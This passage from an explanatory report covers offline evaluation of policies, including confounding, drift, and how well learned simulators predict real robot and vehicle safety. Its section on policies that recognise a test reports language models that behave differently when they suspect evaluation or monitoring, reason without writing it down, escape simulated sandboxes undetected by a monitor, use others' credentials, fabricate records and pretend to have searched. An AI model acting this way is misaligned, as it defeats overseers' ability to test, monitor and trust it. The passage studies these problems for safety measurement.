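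The effective sample size, as a share of the 2,000 games, was 0.00 for all three hacking policies tested and 0.64 for a harmless variant. But it was only 0.03 for a policy that had become much better at the game, and 0.12 for one that had become worse without hacking. Low coverage was a sign that a policy had moved far from the old one, but not of why. In a later comparison of a hacking policy with a harmless one at a similar distance from the old policy, none of six measures based on the logs met the test for detecting hacking specifically.

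The share of a policy's guesses that the old policy would almost never make looked like a more promising measure. It was at most 0.05 for the harmless policies, 0.12 for the one that had become worse, and 0.15 to 0.16 for the hackers. However, a policy whose real performance had barely changed also scored 0.12. The experiment used one small model, one random seed and one flawed score, and the author calls the pattern a candidate rather than a detector. Where coverage was good enough, the logs gave accurate estimates, such as 0.365 for the policy that had become worse, whose real score was 0.355.

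## Hidden causes, changing conditions and policies that recognise a test

An offline estimate of a policy's performance can be wrong even when the log contains thousands of records of every action in every recorded state. One reason is that an unrecorded factor may have influenced both the choice of action and the result.

### A cause that nobody recorded

Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill. The doctors can see which patients these are and treat them more often, but the log doesn't include severity.

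| Patients | Share the doctors treat | Deaths if treated | Deaths if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| Mild | 20% | 5% | 10% |

Treatment lowers the death rate in both groups. But 80% of the treated patients are severe, so the death rate among them in the log is 0.8 · 30% + 0.2 · 5% = 25%. Only 20% of the untreated patients are severe, and 16% of the untreated die. An evaluator who uses these figures without adjustment would predict a 25% death rate from treating everyone and 16% from treating no one. The real rates are 17.5% and 25%, so the evaluator would choose the worse policy.

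Statisticians call this confounding. Held-out records can't reveal it, because the same doctors produced them, and a model that predicts 25% and 16% matches them perfectly. Importance sampling gives the same wrong answers if the engineers estimate the action probabilities from the log, where half of all patients received treatment. It would give the correct 17.5% if the hospital had recorded each patient's actual chance of treatment, 80% or 20%, even without recording severity. The warehouse robot's log has no confounding because its old policy went fast 10% of the time whatever the situation. If the policy had gone fast only when a camera showed an empty aisle, and the log had kept the speeds but not the images, fast steps would look much safer than they are near people.

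A larger log doesn't help. A second hospital could have patients who are all alike, doctors who treat half of them at random, and a treatment that raises the death rate from 16% to 25%. The best policy there would be to treat no one, but the hospital's log would look exactly like the first hospital's, however many patients it contained.

*Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2023) applies this well-known result to digital twins, which are simulations of a particular real process, such as a patient's physiology. The paper defines a twin as correct if, for every starting state and sequence of actions, it predicts the distribution of outcomes that would follow if somebody actually took those actions. If the people in the log sometimes acted differently from the sequence in question, the data alone can't determine that distribution.

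Most offline methods therefore assume that there is no unmeasured confounding, meaning that each logged action depended only on recorded information and independent chance. A randomised trial makes this true by design. It is also true if engineers log every input the old policy used. According to Cornish and colleagues, researchers widely accept that the assumption rarely holds for ordinary records of human decisions.

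### Bounds that hold whatever the hidden cause

Without that assumption, engineers can still calculate limits on the answer. The economist Charles Manski published the basic method in 1990. Let Y(a) be the outcome if everyone received the actions a, and suppose it must lie between y_lo and y_up. Where the logged actions A match a, the log contains the outcome. Where they don't, the method fills in the lowest or highest possible value:

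E[ 1(A = a) · Y + 1(A ≠ a) · y_lo ] ≤ E[Y(a)] ≤ E[ 1(A = a) · Y + 1(A ≠ a) · y_up ]

Here 1(…) is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In the hospital, half of the patients were treated and 25% of that half died, which is 12.5% of all patients. If everyone had been treated, the other half might all have survived or all have died, so the overall death rate would have been between 12.5% and 62.5%.

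The width of these bounds, as a share of the full range from y_lo to y_up, is 1 − P(A = a). In the hospital that is 0.5, and more data doesn't reduce it. The bounds become almost useless for long sequences of decisions. If doctors make ten decisions and each has an 80% chance of matching the new policy, only 11% of the records match throughout and the width is 0.89. The method also can't show which of the hospital's two policies is better, because the difference in death rates between treating everyone and treating no one could be anything from −45.5 to +54.5 percentage points.

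A limit on the strength of the hidden cause narrows the range. Suppose experts assume that every patient's real chance of treatment was between 20% and 80%. Each treated patient then represents between 1.25 and 5 patients, and these weights must average 2, because half of the patients received treatment. The most extreme weights that satisfy both conditions give the new bounds.

| Policy | Deaths, taking the log at face value | Bounds without assumptions | Bounds with the 20–80% assumption | Real deaths |
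|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 25% | 12.5% to 62.5% | 15.6% to 53.1% | 17.5% |
| Treat no one | 16% | 8% to 58% | 10% to 40% | 25% |

The ranges still overlap, and the log can't confirm that the assumption is true.

Cornish and colleagues narrow the bounds without an extra assumption by asking about a more specific group. Suppose doctors give 90% of patients a drug on the first day. Blood pressure stays low in a fifth of those patients, and the doctors repeat the drug for 90% of that fifth but only 5% of the rest. About 20% of all records then show the drug on both days, so the bounds are 0.80 wide. For patients whose pressure would stay low after the first dose, the width is 0.42. It can't be smaller because the calculation has to include every patient who missed the first dose, since nobody knows how they would have responded. Cornish and colleagues prove that no method can improve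 on these bounds without further assumptions.

### Falsifying a digital twin

Logged data can't show that a digital twin is correct, so Cornish and colleagues use the bounds to look for cases where it is wrong. A twin that predicts a 10% death rate if everyone were treated must be wrong, because 12.5% of all patients in the log were treated and died. This conclusion holds whatever the doctors saw but didn't record.

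The more obvious test is to compare the twin's prediction with the logged death rate among treated patients, which is 25%. This test would reject a correct twin, which predicts 17.5%, and pass one that predicted 25% because of the confounding.

The bounds are estimates, so the test has to allow for sampling error. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which is valid for any sample size. At 95% confidence, the hospital would typically need about 2,400 records to reject the twin that predicts 10%. The engineers can use separate data to choose which outcomes, patient groups and treatments to test. The method doesn't depend on how the twin works inside, so it could also test a neural network trained on the same log.

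The team applied the test to the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body, using records of intensive-care patients with sepsis. In that case, asking about specific groups made the bounds substantially more informative. But a twin that passes may still be badly wrong. In the hospital example, a twin would pass even if it predicted that 60% of patients would die if everyone were treated.

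### When conditions change

A log records the past, so an estimate of future harm needs an assumption about what will stay the same. The easiest change to handle is a different mix of situations, where each action still has the same effect in each recorded state. If the hospital had recorded severity and the share of severe patients rose from 50% to 70%, it could reweight the two groups and predict that 22.5% of patients would die if everyone were treated. Without severity in the log, the hospital would see only an unexplained rise in deaths, from 25% to 27.6% among treated patients and from 16% to 21.1% among untreated patients.

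If the dynamics themselves change, engineers need a limit on how fast they change. Suppose wear on the warehouse robot's brakes raises the collision risk of a fast step by at most 0.0001 a month. Six months after the log ends, the risk is at most 0.0026 per step, and the always-fast policy has a collision in at most 2.6% of episodes. After two years the limit is 4.3%. These figures also depend on the original estimate of 0.002 per step, which has its own error.

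A common response to drift is to keep refitting the model to new data. Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, show that this can fail because the new data come only from actions the current policy takes. A shop that keeps placing the same orders and sells out, for example, can't tell whether customers would have bought more. The team calls a drift invisible if it makes a different action best but data from the current policy can't reveal this. If the drift continues, the total loss can grow with the square of time. If the shop's missed gain rises by $1 a week, it has lost $55 after 10 weeks and $5,050 after 100.

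The same problem affects safety equipment. A robot that rarely brakes hard produces almost no data on hard braking, so its everyday log may not show that its brakes have worn and it now needs more distance to stop than its safety filter allows.

Finding an invisible change requires trying an action that the current policy avoids, which usually gives a worse result if nothing has changed. Parikh and colleagues compare trying such actions everywhere with running an experiment on a random sample for a fixed period. They favour the experiment when a bad action is expensive and the system may not have changed, because a budget can limit the loss. In their simulation of vending machines, refitting worked best when mistakes were expensive and demand shifted at only a few machines. When demand shifted at many machines, experiments did best in most scenarios. The losses in these comparisons are lost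 sales, but a warehouse testing whether fast passes near people were still as dangerous as before would have to accept some risk of injury.

### People who react to the policy

Sometimes the new policy causes the change. Workers who see robots go fast all day may become more careful, or they may stop noticing them. Suppose s is the share of steps on which the robots go fast. Here are two possible formulas for the collision risk of a fast step:

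- Workers stop noticing: risk = 0.001 + 0.01 · s
- Workers become careful: risk = 0.0022 − 0.002 · s

With the old policy, s = 0.1 and both formulas give 0.002, so they fit the log equally well. For the always-fast policy, the first predicts a collision in 10.5% of episodes and the second in 0.2%. Researchers call predictions that change what they predict "performative", and Parikh and colleagues mention models designed for this case.

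Logs from several warehouses whose robots went fast at different rates could help separate the two formulas, provided the warehouses were otherwise comparable. If no warehouse had gone beyond s = 0.5, predicting for s = 1 would still require assuming the shape of the relationship. If the reaction depends only on something measurable, such as how many fast passes a worker has seen that week, engineers can add it to the state and use the ordinary methods, as long as the log covers it.

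A trial that switches between the two policies in the same aisle can also give the wrong answer, because workers would react to the mixture. To measure the full effect, a whole warehouse has to use the new policy long enough for habits to form.

### Policies that recognise a test

Large language models that work as agents read long texts before they act, and those texts often contain clues that a situation is artificial. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the cases it treats as real and in none of those it treats as tests. If it recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 5% of real cases for tests, evaluators will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.2%, but the rate in real use will be 1.9%. Adding more test cases of the same kind makes the 0.2% estimate more precise but does not bring it closer to 1.9%.

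The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release. According to its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, adds that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are monitored.

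Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. But the model's outputs expressed suspicion of being tested more often than those of earlier Claude models. Anthropic believes this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The company therefore also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and studies of the model's internal workings.

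*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a measurement from the model's system card, the safety document Anthropic publishes with a release. In 43% of audit transcripts, internal signals linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

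Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes an earlier experiment in which Anthropic's researchers changed the model's test awareness directly, by suppressing internal signals associated with fake situations. The model then mentioned tests much less, and in some cases it misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests explained only part of its improvement.

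Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen at OpenAI on whether models respect warnings while they work. All six models did worse in the test than in comparable real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered most. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they guessed correctly that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, which calls for the opposite behaviour. The match between test and real cases was approximate, but the result means that evaluators can't simply lower test scores on the assumption that tests overstate performance. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that scored better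 on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test remained useful for comparing models.

### Making tests resemble real use

Developers first need to measure how recognisable their tests are. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) does this by counting how often a model mentions a test unprompted, and by asking it to tell test transcripts from records of the institute's own everyday use. The first measure can miss a great deal because, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions, a model's silence isn't evidence that it is unaware. Newer models can also do more thinking without writing it down. 凤凰网 reports that in AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out its working. The problems would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for those that earlier models could solve this way.

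Evaluators can make tests realistic by building them from real use. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes Anthropic's scenarios, which are based on real internal transcripts and set in realistic computer systems. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) go further by replaying real conversations between users and an older OpenAI model. They remove identifying details, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and let the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then count misbehaviour in the replies.

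Replaying conversations is a form of offline evaluation in which the old policy supplies the states and the new one takes a single action. A separate copy of GPT-5.2, asked which transcripts came from tests, classified 98.9% to 100% of traditional test transcripts as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

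The team forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 and compared them with the rates after release. Across this and two earlier releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When a rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts, in the categories where the team could compare the two. But overall, the method was no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model. Its worst error was for using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched, where it forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and the real figure was 35.2.

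Changes in what users asked explained little of the largest errors. Most came from differences between the replay software and the real product, and without those differences the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues warn that changes in what users ask may matter more if a new model gains abilities that lead people to use it in new ways.

Agents that use tools are harder to replay, because a test with real tools could send emails or delete files. The team has another language model simulate the tools' responses and gives it access to the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services. At first, a detector shown a real and a simulated transcript mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had all these aids, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

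We can use total variation, the measure used earlier for model errors, to work out how much such a result can prove. If test inputs and real inputs differ by a total variation of τ, a model's misbehaviour rate can't differ between them by more than τ. The best possible detector, shown one input at a time from an equal mix of the two, is right in (1 + τ) / 2 of cases. If it is right 55% of the time, τ is 0.1, and a model could misbehave in 10% of real cases without misbehaving in any of the tests. If an actual detector does no better than guessing, τ may still be large, because a more capable model may notice clues the detector missed. OpenAI warns that environments that seem realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

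Even a perfectly realistic test can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. OpenAI therefore also uses AI agents that search for failures by repeatedly changing the situation. These agents have found models that used other people's credentials or made up records to replace lost data.

A safety filter with a valid guarantee works for any policy, including one that behaves well only in tests. Language-model agents rarely have such a filter, because nobody can define a safe set for everything they might do. Developers commonly use a second model to monitor the agent instead, which gives much weaker protection. 凤凰网 reports that 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts to break out of the least protected of AISI's simulated test environments succeeded without an alarm, up from less than 15% for earlier models. The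 monitor in these tests saw only the agent's actions. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and it refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

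## How well learned simulators predict real robots and vehicles

A learned simulator can correctly rank two policies by failure rate even when its estimates of those rates are wrong. Much of the evidence from real robots concerns ranking, which is the easier task.

### Why ranking is easier than measuring

The simulation identity writes the gap between a policy's real and predicted cost as a sum of one-step errors along the policy's real path. Let e_π(s, a) be the one-step error for policy π, which is the expression in square brackets in that identity. Subtracting the identity for a second policy μ gives

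[J(π) − J(μ)] − [Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(μ)] = Σₜ E_π[ e_π(sₜ, aₜ) ] − Σₜ E_μ[ e_μ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The left side is the error in the predicted difference between the policies. An error that affects both policies equally appears in both sums on the right and cancels. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (Ariq and Ahmad, 2026) derives the same formula for rewards, with later steps discounted.

Suppose stock falling from the warehouse shelves causes a collision with probability 0.001 at every step, whatever the robot's speed, and the model leaves this out. Over ten steps, this adds 100 collisions per 10,000 episodes to every policy. The model predicts 40 collisions for the 20% policy and 100 for the 50% policy, when the real figures are 140 and 200. It correctly predicts the difference of 60 between the policies, but wrongly predicts that the 20% policy stays within the budget of 50.

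Errors that depend on the action cancel only in part. Ariq and Ahmad bound what remains by splitting each policy's one-step error into a shared part g and a remainder. For an episode of H steps, their bound becomes

error in the predicted difference ≤ H · ( ε_π + ε_μ + span(g) · TV )

ε_π and ε_μ are the largest remainders for the two policies, span(g) is the difference between the highest and lowest values of g, and TV is the total variation between the policies' average occupancies. Suppose the model gives fast steps a collision risk of 0.0015 instead of 0.002. The shared error is then 0.0005 for a fast step and 0 for a slow one, with no remainder. The 20% and 50% policies differ on 30% of their steps, so the bound is 10 · 0.0005 · 0.3 = 0.0015, or 15 collisions per 10,000 episodes. The model predicts 30 and 75 collisions, a difference of 45 instead of 60, so its error is 15, which equals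 the bound. Adding the two policies' separate errors, 10 and 25, would have given a looser bound of 35.

The last term suggests that rankings should be most reliable for versions of a policy from the same training run, because they tend to visit similar states and so their occupancies differ little. Policies from different algorithms, or policies optimised at length inside the model, should be harder to rank.

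### Ninety policies on two simulated bodies

Ariq and Ahmad tested these predictions against a conventional physics simulator, which stood in for the real world. They used two tasks, making a simulated cheetah run and making a two-legged figure walk. For each task they trained three learning algorithms with three random seeds each and took five snapshots from every training run, which gave 45 policies. Their learned model was an ensemble of five networks fitted to 500,000 recorded steps. They ran each policy for 128 rollouts of 500 steps in the model and for 50 episodes in the physics simulator.

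The rankings agreed well. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, was 0.962 for the cheetah and 0.800 for the walker, so the model ordered about 98% and 90% of the 990 pairs correctly. It ranked the walkers this well even though its highest predicted score for any of them was 136.5 and the highest real score was 171.0.

Prediction errors cancelled much more for walkers than for cheetahs. For pairs from the same training run, the error in the predicted difference was 11% of the two separate errors combined for walkers and 67% for cheetahs. Among walkers, 4.4% of pairs from the same run were ranked in the wrong order, compared with 19.1% of pairs from different seeds. Among cheetahs, errors cancelled slightly less within a run than between runs, so coming from the same run doesn't guarantee a reliable comparison.

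A good overall ranking also didn't ensure that the top-ranked policy was a good choice. As the number of candidate policies for the walker grew from 8 to 32, the loss from picking the one the model ranked highest rose from 0.047 to 0.083 on a normalised scale. With more candidates, the model is more likely to greatly overestimate at least one of them. For the cheetah, the loss was close to zero and shrank further as the number of candidates grew.

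The study's selection method, RAVEL, uses the model to decide which policies to compare, but eliminates a policy only when real episodes show that another is better. Its confidence intervals contained the true difference more than 99.7% of the time, but they were so wide that 64 real episodes settled only 13.2% of decisions for the cheetah and none for the walker.

The formula explains much of this. With eight candidates, eight trials per comparison and 95% confidence, the margin is about 1.6 times the assumed limit on the model's error in a comparison. The assumed limit is itself a tighter margin and requires no trials. The formula gives a smaller margin than that limit only after about 22 trials per comparison.

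Ariq and Ahmad started both policies from the same state, hoping that the model's errors for the two would be correlated and that they would therefore need fewer trials. The correlation was only 0.007 for the cheetah and 0.090 for the walker. Two policies that start in the same position soon move differently, and the model's errors for them then differ too. The errors can therefore cancel on average over many episodes even if they don't cancel in any particular pair of episodes.

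In the last experiment, ten policies per body received 500 more training updates against the frozen model. Their real scores fell by an average of 22.4 for the cheetah and 28.5 for the walker, while their predicted scores fell by only 4.6 and 17.5, about a fifth and three fifths of the real drops. This differs from the usual account of model exploitation, in which predicted scores rise. In one case, however, a cheetah policy's predicted score did rise slightly, from 372 to 373, while its real score dropped from 329 to 150. RAVEL detected none of these failures with two or four trials. With eight, it detected two thirds of them for the cheetah and none for the walker.

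### Video models tested against real robots

Studies with physical robots have to use camera images instead of the short list of numbers that describes a simulated cheetah. In most of these studies, the learned model runs in closed loop, so the policy reacts to the images the model predicts. An easier test replays actions recorded on the real robot, so the policy never has to respond to the model's mistakes.

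In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) adapted the company's video generator, Veo, to predict what four cameras on a two-armed robot would record. They ran eight versions of a robot policy in closed loop in this simulator and compared the results with more than 1,600 real trials. The ordinary test covered five tasks in 80 combinations of scene and instruction, with some instructions misspelled or translated. Each episode lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it succeeded.

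The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately. Its predicted success rates rose roughly in line with the real ones but were too low. An engineer could have used them to pick the best version, but not to predict how often it would succeed.

The team then edited the starting images to change the background, add a small or large soft toy, or replace the object the robot had to handle. They rebuilt the edited scenes in the real world. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that toys would affect success least and a new object most. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, but this figure comes from only one policy under four kinds of change. In the wider comparison of five policies, the simulator had the most trouble telling them apart when the object was new, because all five did badly.

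Edited scenes also let the team look for dangerous behaviour without endangering anyone. The team generated scenes that paired a hazard with an ambiguous request, used a language model to filter out unsuitable ones, and ran the policy in the rest. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when asked to grab a red block quickly, and closed a laptop on a pair of scissors when asked to close it. The team repeated both scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour.

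This use of a simulator doesn't require accurate probabilities, because engineers can check a simulated accident on a real robot, and a false alarm wastes only their time. But they rebuild only the scenes in which the simulator showed a failure, so they learn nothing about failures it missed. The simulator is also known to model contact and small objects poorly, and accidents tend to involve both. In one rollout, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else.

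*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest correlation, 0.989, between policies' average scores in simulation and the leaderboard of RoboArena, a benchmark in which several laboratories test policies on real robots. The researchers took starting images from RoboArena and ran eight policies in closed loop for 30 simulated seconds at a time. A language model that can interpret images scored each of the 4,186 rollouts from 0 to 5.

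That score is designed for ranking policies. If an object vanishes just as the robot touches it, the policy still gets 3 points for reaching the right object, because the error is in the video. But a score of 3 doesn't show what the real robot would have done next. The correlation was 0.901 when only successes were counted. With eight policies, the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.54 to 0.98 for that correlation.

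Jeon and colleagues also changed the backgrounds in the simulator to settings such as a spacecraft, a mine and an operating room. The scores still had a correlation of 0.970 with the leaderboard. However, the leaderboard comes from ordinary rooms, and nobody ran the policies in a real spacecraft. The result shows that the ranking stays much the same when the simulated background changes, but not whether the simulator accurately predicts how robots would perform in those places.

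*WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (Jain, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests its model, WEAVER, in an easier way, by replaying recorded actions from two policies on five tasks. The correlation between predicted and real results covers at most ten combinations of policy and task, with 20 trials per task. Without data from the team's own robot, the model underestimated success. After fine-tuning on 50 real episodes per task, the correlation reached 0.87. Only the fine-tuned version correctly predicted coffee beans scattering across the table. Because the replayed actions came from real runs, this part of the study shows how well the model reconstructs past episodes, and no such recordings exist for a policy that has never run on the robot.

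Jain and colleagues also tested the model more directly by using it to choose among four short action sequences proposed by the policy. The real robot then carried out the selected sequence, which raised average success by about 15%. The model was therefore good enough to find better actions, a task that again depends on comparing options.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, compared success rates in closed loop on four tasks, such as folding a paper box and pouring fries from a container, and on the separate stages of each task. The agreement they show is across tasks and stages, not across policies. Their model's success rates were closer to the real ones than those of three models from a public competition, which often predicted too much success. (The 14.9% improvement they advertise is a gain on measures of video quality and motion, not on agreement with real outcomes.)

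| Learned simulator | What the comparison covers | How the model ran | Agreement with real robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo | 8 policies, 5 of them in edited scenes | Closed loop, 8 seconds | Accurate ranking, success rates too low |
| RoboWorld | 8 policies | Closed loop, 30 seconds | 0.989 on a 0–5 score, 0.901 on success |
| WEAVER | 2 policies on 5 tasks | Replayed actions, up to 40 seconds | 0.87 on success after fine-tuning |
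| GigaWorld-1 | 4 tasks and their stages | Closed loop | Closer to real success rates than three rivals |

The direction of the error differs between simulators. Veo and the untuned WEAVER were too pessimistic, while the competition models were often too optimistic. So engineers can't apply a standard correction or assume that a learned simulator's errors are conservative.

### Which measures identify a good simulator

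Ma and colleagues also used the competition to test which automatic measures identify a good evaluator. People graded complete rollouts, assembled from 324,000 segments, on a scale from 0 to 3. A rollout scored 2 or 3 if its outcome matched the real one and 0 or 1 if it didn't, with the higher grade in each case for better video. The team then calculated how strongly each automatic measure correlated with these grades.

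The measure of how recognisable objects stay from frame to frame had a correlation of 0.88. Background stability had a correlation of −0.45, because a model that doesn't respond to the robot's actions and produces a still picture scores perfectly on it. A language model's rating of physical realism was also useless, with a correlation of −0.11.

Visual fidelity metrics did well as a group, with an average correlation of 0.78. This seems to conflict with the CURE study, in which selecting decisions by image quality made them worse. Part of the explanation may be that good video raises the grades, which accounts for some of the correlation. The two studies also measured different things, since CURE scored the decisions a planner made with the model.

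Prediction length also mattered, since several general video models started out plausibly but failed to keep the viewpoint or the identity of objects consistent over 40 seconds. Adding a memory that always keeps the first image, along with a selection of later ones, improved one of these models considerably.

### How, where and when policies fail

A simulator can match a policy's success rate but show it failing for the wrong reasons. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven world models for this problem, all in closed loop. Most of the study compared the models with a conventional simulator, on 20 two-armed tasks in RoboTwin and ten one-armed tasks in LIBERO. A smaller part compared them with 400 runs of a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1.

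Even on plain success rates, the agreement was much weaker than in the studies above. Across five policies per RoboTwin task, the best of the seven models had an average correlation of 0.597 with the reference simulator, and two had negative correlations. Chance explains little of this, since two runs of the reference simulator had a correlation of 0.942 with each other.

In the first test of failures, two experts sorted the policies' failures by cause into planning errors, such as reaching for the wrong object, and execution errors, such as dropping the right one. The models' rates for each kind of error were off by 16 to 34 percentage points on average, while two runs of the reference differed by 6 points. A developer who relied on such a model might spend months improving a robot's grip when the problem was its choice of object.

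The second test measured how well the models predicted the stage at which a policy failed. The correlation across policies was between −0.12 and 0.10 for the seven models, compared with 0.90 for repeat runs. When sorting blocks by size, one policy failed to grasp the small block in 66% of reference episodes and failed to place a block in 16%. The corresponding rates in the world model DreamDojo were 6% and 46%.

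The third test, the most relevant to safety, measured whether a world model can find the point at which a small change in the scene makes a policy fail. Zhang and colleagues moved, rotated or resized one object in small steps and looked for neighbouring conditions whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points. They selected 60 such pairs in RoboTwin and remeasured their reference success rates with fresh random seeds, so that lucky runs in the first search wouldn't exaggerate the changes. Each world model then ran the same policy ten times in each condition.

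In 400 of the 420 comparisons (95.2%), the model underestimated the change in success rate. In one example, a policy that picks up a bottle succeeded every time when the bottle was turned 60 degrees and never when it was turned 80. Four models predicted the success rate would rise, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a drop of only 20 points.

The models also often misidentified which condition was less reliable. The best model for each kind of change was right in 69% of cases for position, 59% for orientation and 76% for size. No model was best at all three. Ctrl-World had the best result for size but was right in only 36% of cases for orientation. In LIBERO, no model exceeded 18% for any kind of change. Predicting no difference counts as wrong, and some models predicted a success rate of zero in both conditions. A simulator that predicts poor performance everywhere can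 seem cautious without showing where a policy becomes unsafe.

The 420 comparisons behind the 95.2% figure aren't independent, because all seven models faced the same 60 pairs. Zhang and colleagues also chose those pairs for their steep changes, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary conditions. They ran no boundary test on the real humanoid. On that robot, the best models' predicted rates of planning and execution errors were off by about 9 points, but the model that best tracked where policies failed at sweeping up rubbish was nearly useless at tracking where they failed at collecting clothes.

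### What this means for a safety decision

The high correlations and the missed boundaries are compatible. *WorldFailBench* tested seven models, including Ctrl-World, which served as a comparison for WEAVER, but it didn't test Veo, RoboWorld, WEAVER or GigaWorld-1, and some of these might do better. The studies also measure different things. A leaderboard compares policies of very different quality, averaging each over many scenes, while the boundary test compares a single policy's results in two nearly identical scenes.

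Correlation also doesn't measure how accurately a simulator predicts the size of differences between policies. If five policies really succeed 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% of the time and a simulator predicts 46%, 48%, 50%, 52% and 54%, the correlation is 1, even though the simulator shrinks every difference to a fifth of its true size.

Such shrinkage could reverse the decision about the warehouse robot. Suppose the robot always stops in time on a dry floor and never on a wet one, and 1% of passes take place on a wet floor. It would then have 100 collisions in 10,000 passes, twice the budget. A simulator that predicts a drop of only 20 percentage points on the wet floor, like the better models in the bottle example, would predict 20 collisions, and the robot would be approved. If the same shrinkage affected every competing policy, the simulator could still rank them correctly.

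The same error would mislead engineers who use the simulator to set operating limits, such as the shortest distance at which a robot may pass a person. They would look for the distance at which collisions start to increase, but the simulator would show a gradual increase where the real robot's collision rate rises sharply.

The robot studies also measured events far more common than accidents. Their policies often fail, and in the humanoid tests even the best version failed at least a fifth of the time. The 20% warehouse policy, by comparison, has a collision in 0.4% of episodes. The ordinary Veo test ran 80 episodes per policy, and at that collision rate there is a 73% chance that none of them would include a collision. RoboWorld ran about 520 episodes per policy, which would contain two collisions on average, even in a perfect simulator. Agreement on success rates between 30% and 80% is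 therefore weak evidence that a simulator can accurately predict a 0.4% collision rate.

A simulator that predicts task success well must also pass a separate test of how well it predicts harm, because safer robots are not always more successful. A robot may knock something over and still finish its task, and Bolla's filter made simulated robots safer but lowered the share of tasks they completed.

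The evidence supports using learned simulators to decide which policies deserve real trials and to search for scenes in which a policy might be dangerous. Developers can postpone real trials of policies that perform poorly in the simulator, and can test the dangerous scenes first on hardware. Approving a policy because its simulated failure rate is below a limit requires the simulator to estimate that rate accurately, which none of these studies demonstrated for rare harm.

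### Vehicles

Developers of self-driving cars have an especially strong reason to want such simulators, because the scenes that matter most are too dangerous to stage on a road. Wayve, a British developer, presents its world model GAIA-3 as a tool for safety and evaluation. Choromanski and colleagues cite it as a parallel to their own demonstration of how a world model and edited scenes can help evaluate safety. They also note that conventional driving simulators have had substantial success at predicting real performance, while comparable simulators for robots that handle objects are still at an early stage.

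To show that a car would behave on the road as it does in a generated dangerous scene, a developer would need matched real drives, as in the robot studies, including some in conditions close to the point where the car starts to fail. Showing that the model can generate the scene isn't enough. The robot results can't replace those drives, and Ma and colleagues list safety-critical autonomy among the areas their benchmark doesn't yet cover.

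The boundary problem could be more serious for a car than for a robot arm. Suppose a car is travelling at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h) when a pedestrian steps out 20 m ahead, and its brakes respond half a second later. The car covers 7 m during the delay, which leaves 13 m for braking. On a dry road, where it decelerates at 8 m/s², it needs 12.25 m and stops in time. On a wet road, where it decelerates at 5 m/s², it hits the pedestrian at about 8 m/s (29 km/h).

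A learned simulator would not reproduce this collision if its cars braked at 7.6 m/s² in the rain. The wet road, spray and reflections could all look right, and a viewer would be unlikely to notice that the car stopped too quickly. A developer can catch this kind of error by measuring deceleration in the generated scenes and comparing it with braking tests on a wet track.

Ranking is still useful here because a developer has to choose between versions of its driving software many times before a release. But public safety depends on the released version's actual crash rate, and a simulator could rank every version correctly while getting that rate wrong by a factor of ten.

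## Checking a learned model's verdict with real trials

A simulator that gets a policy's failure rate wrong can still help engineers measure the real rate if they also run some real trials. They run the policy in many simulated scenes, repeat a few of those scenes, chosen at random, in the real world, and compare the paired results to estimate the simulator's bias. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference.

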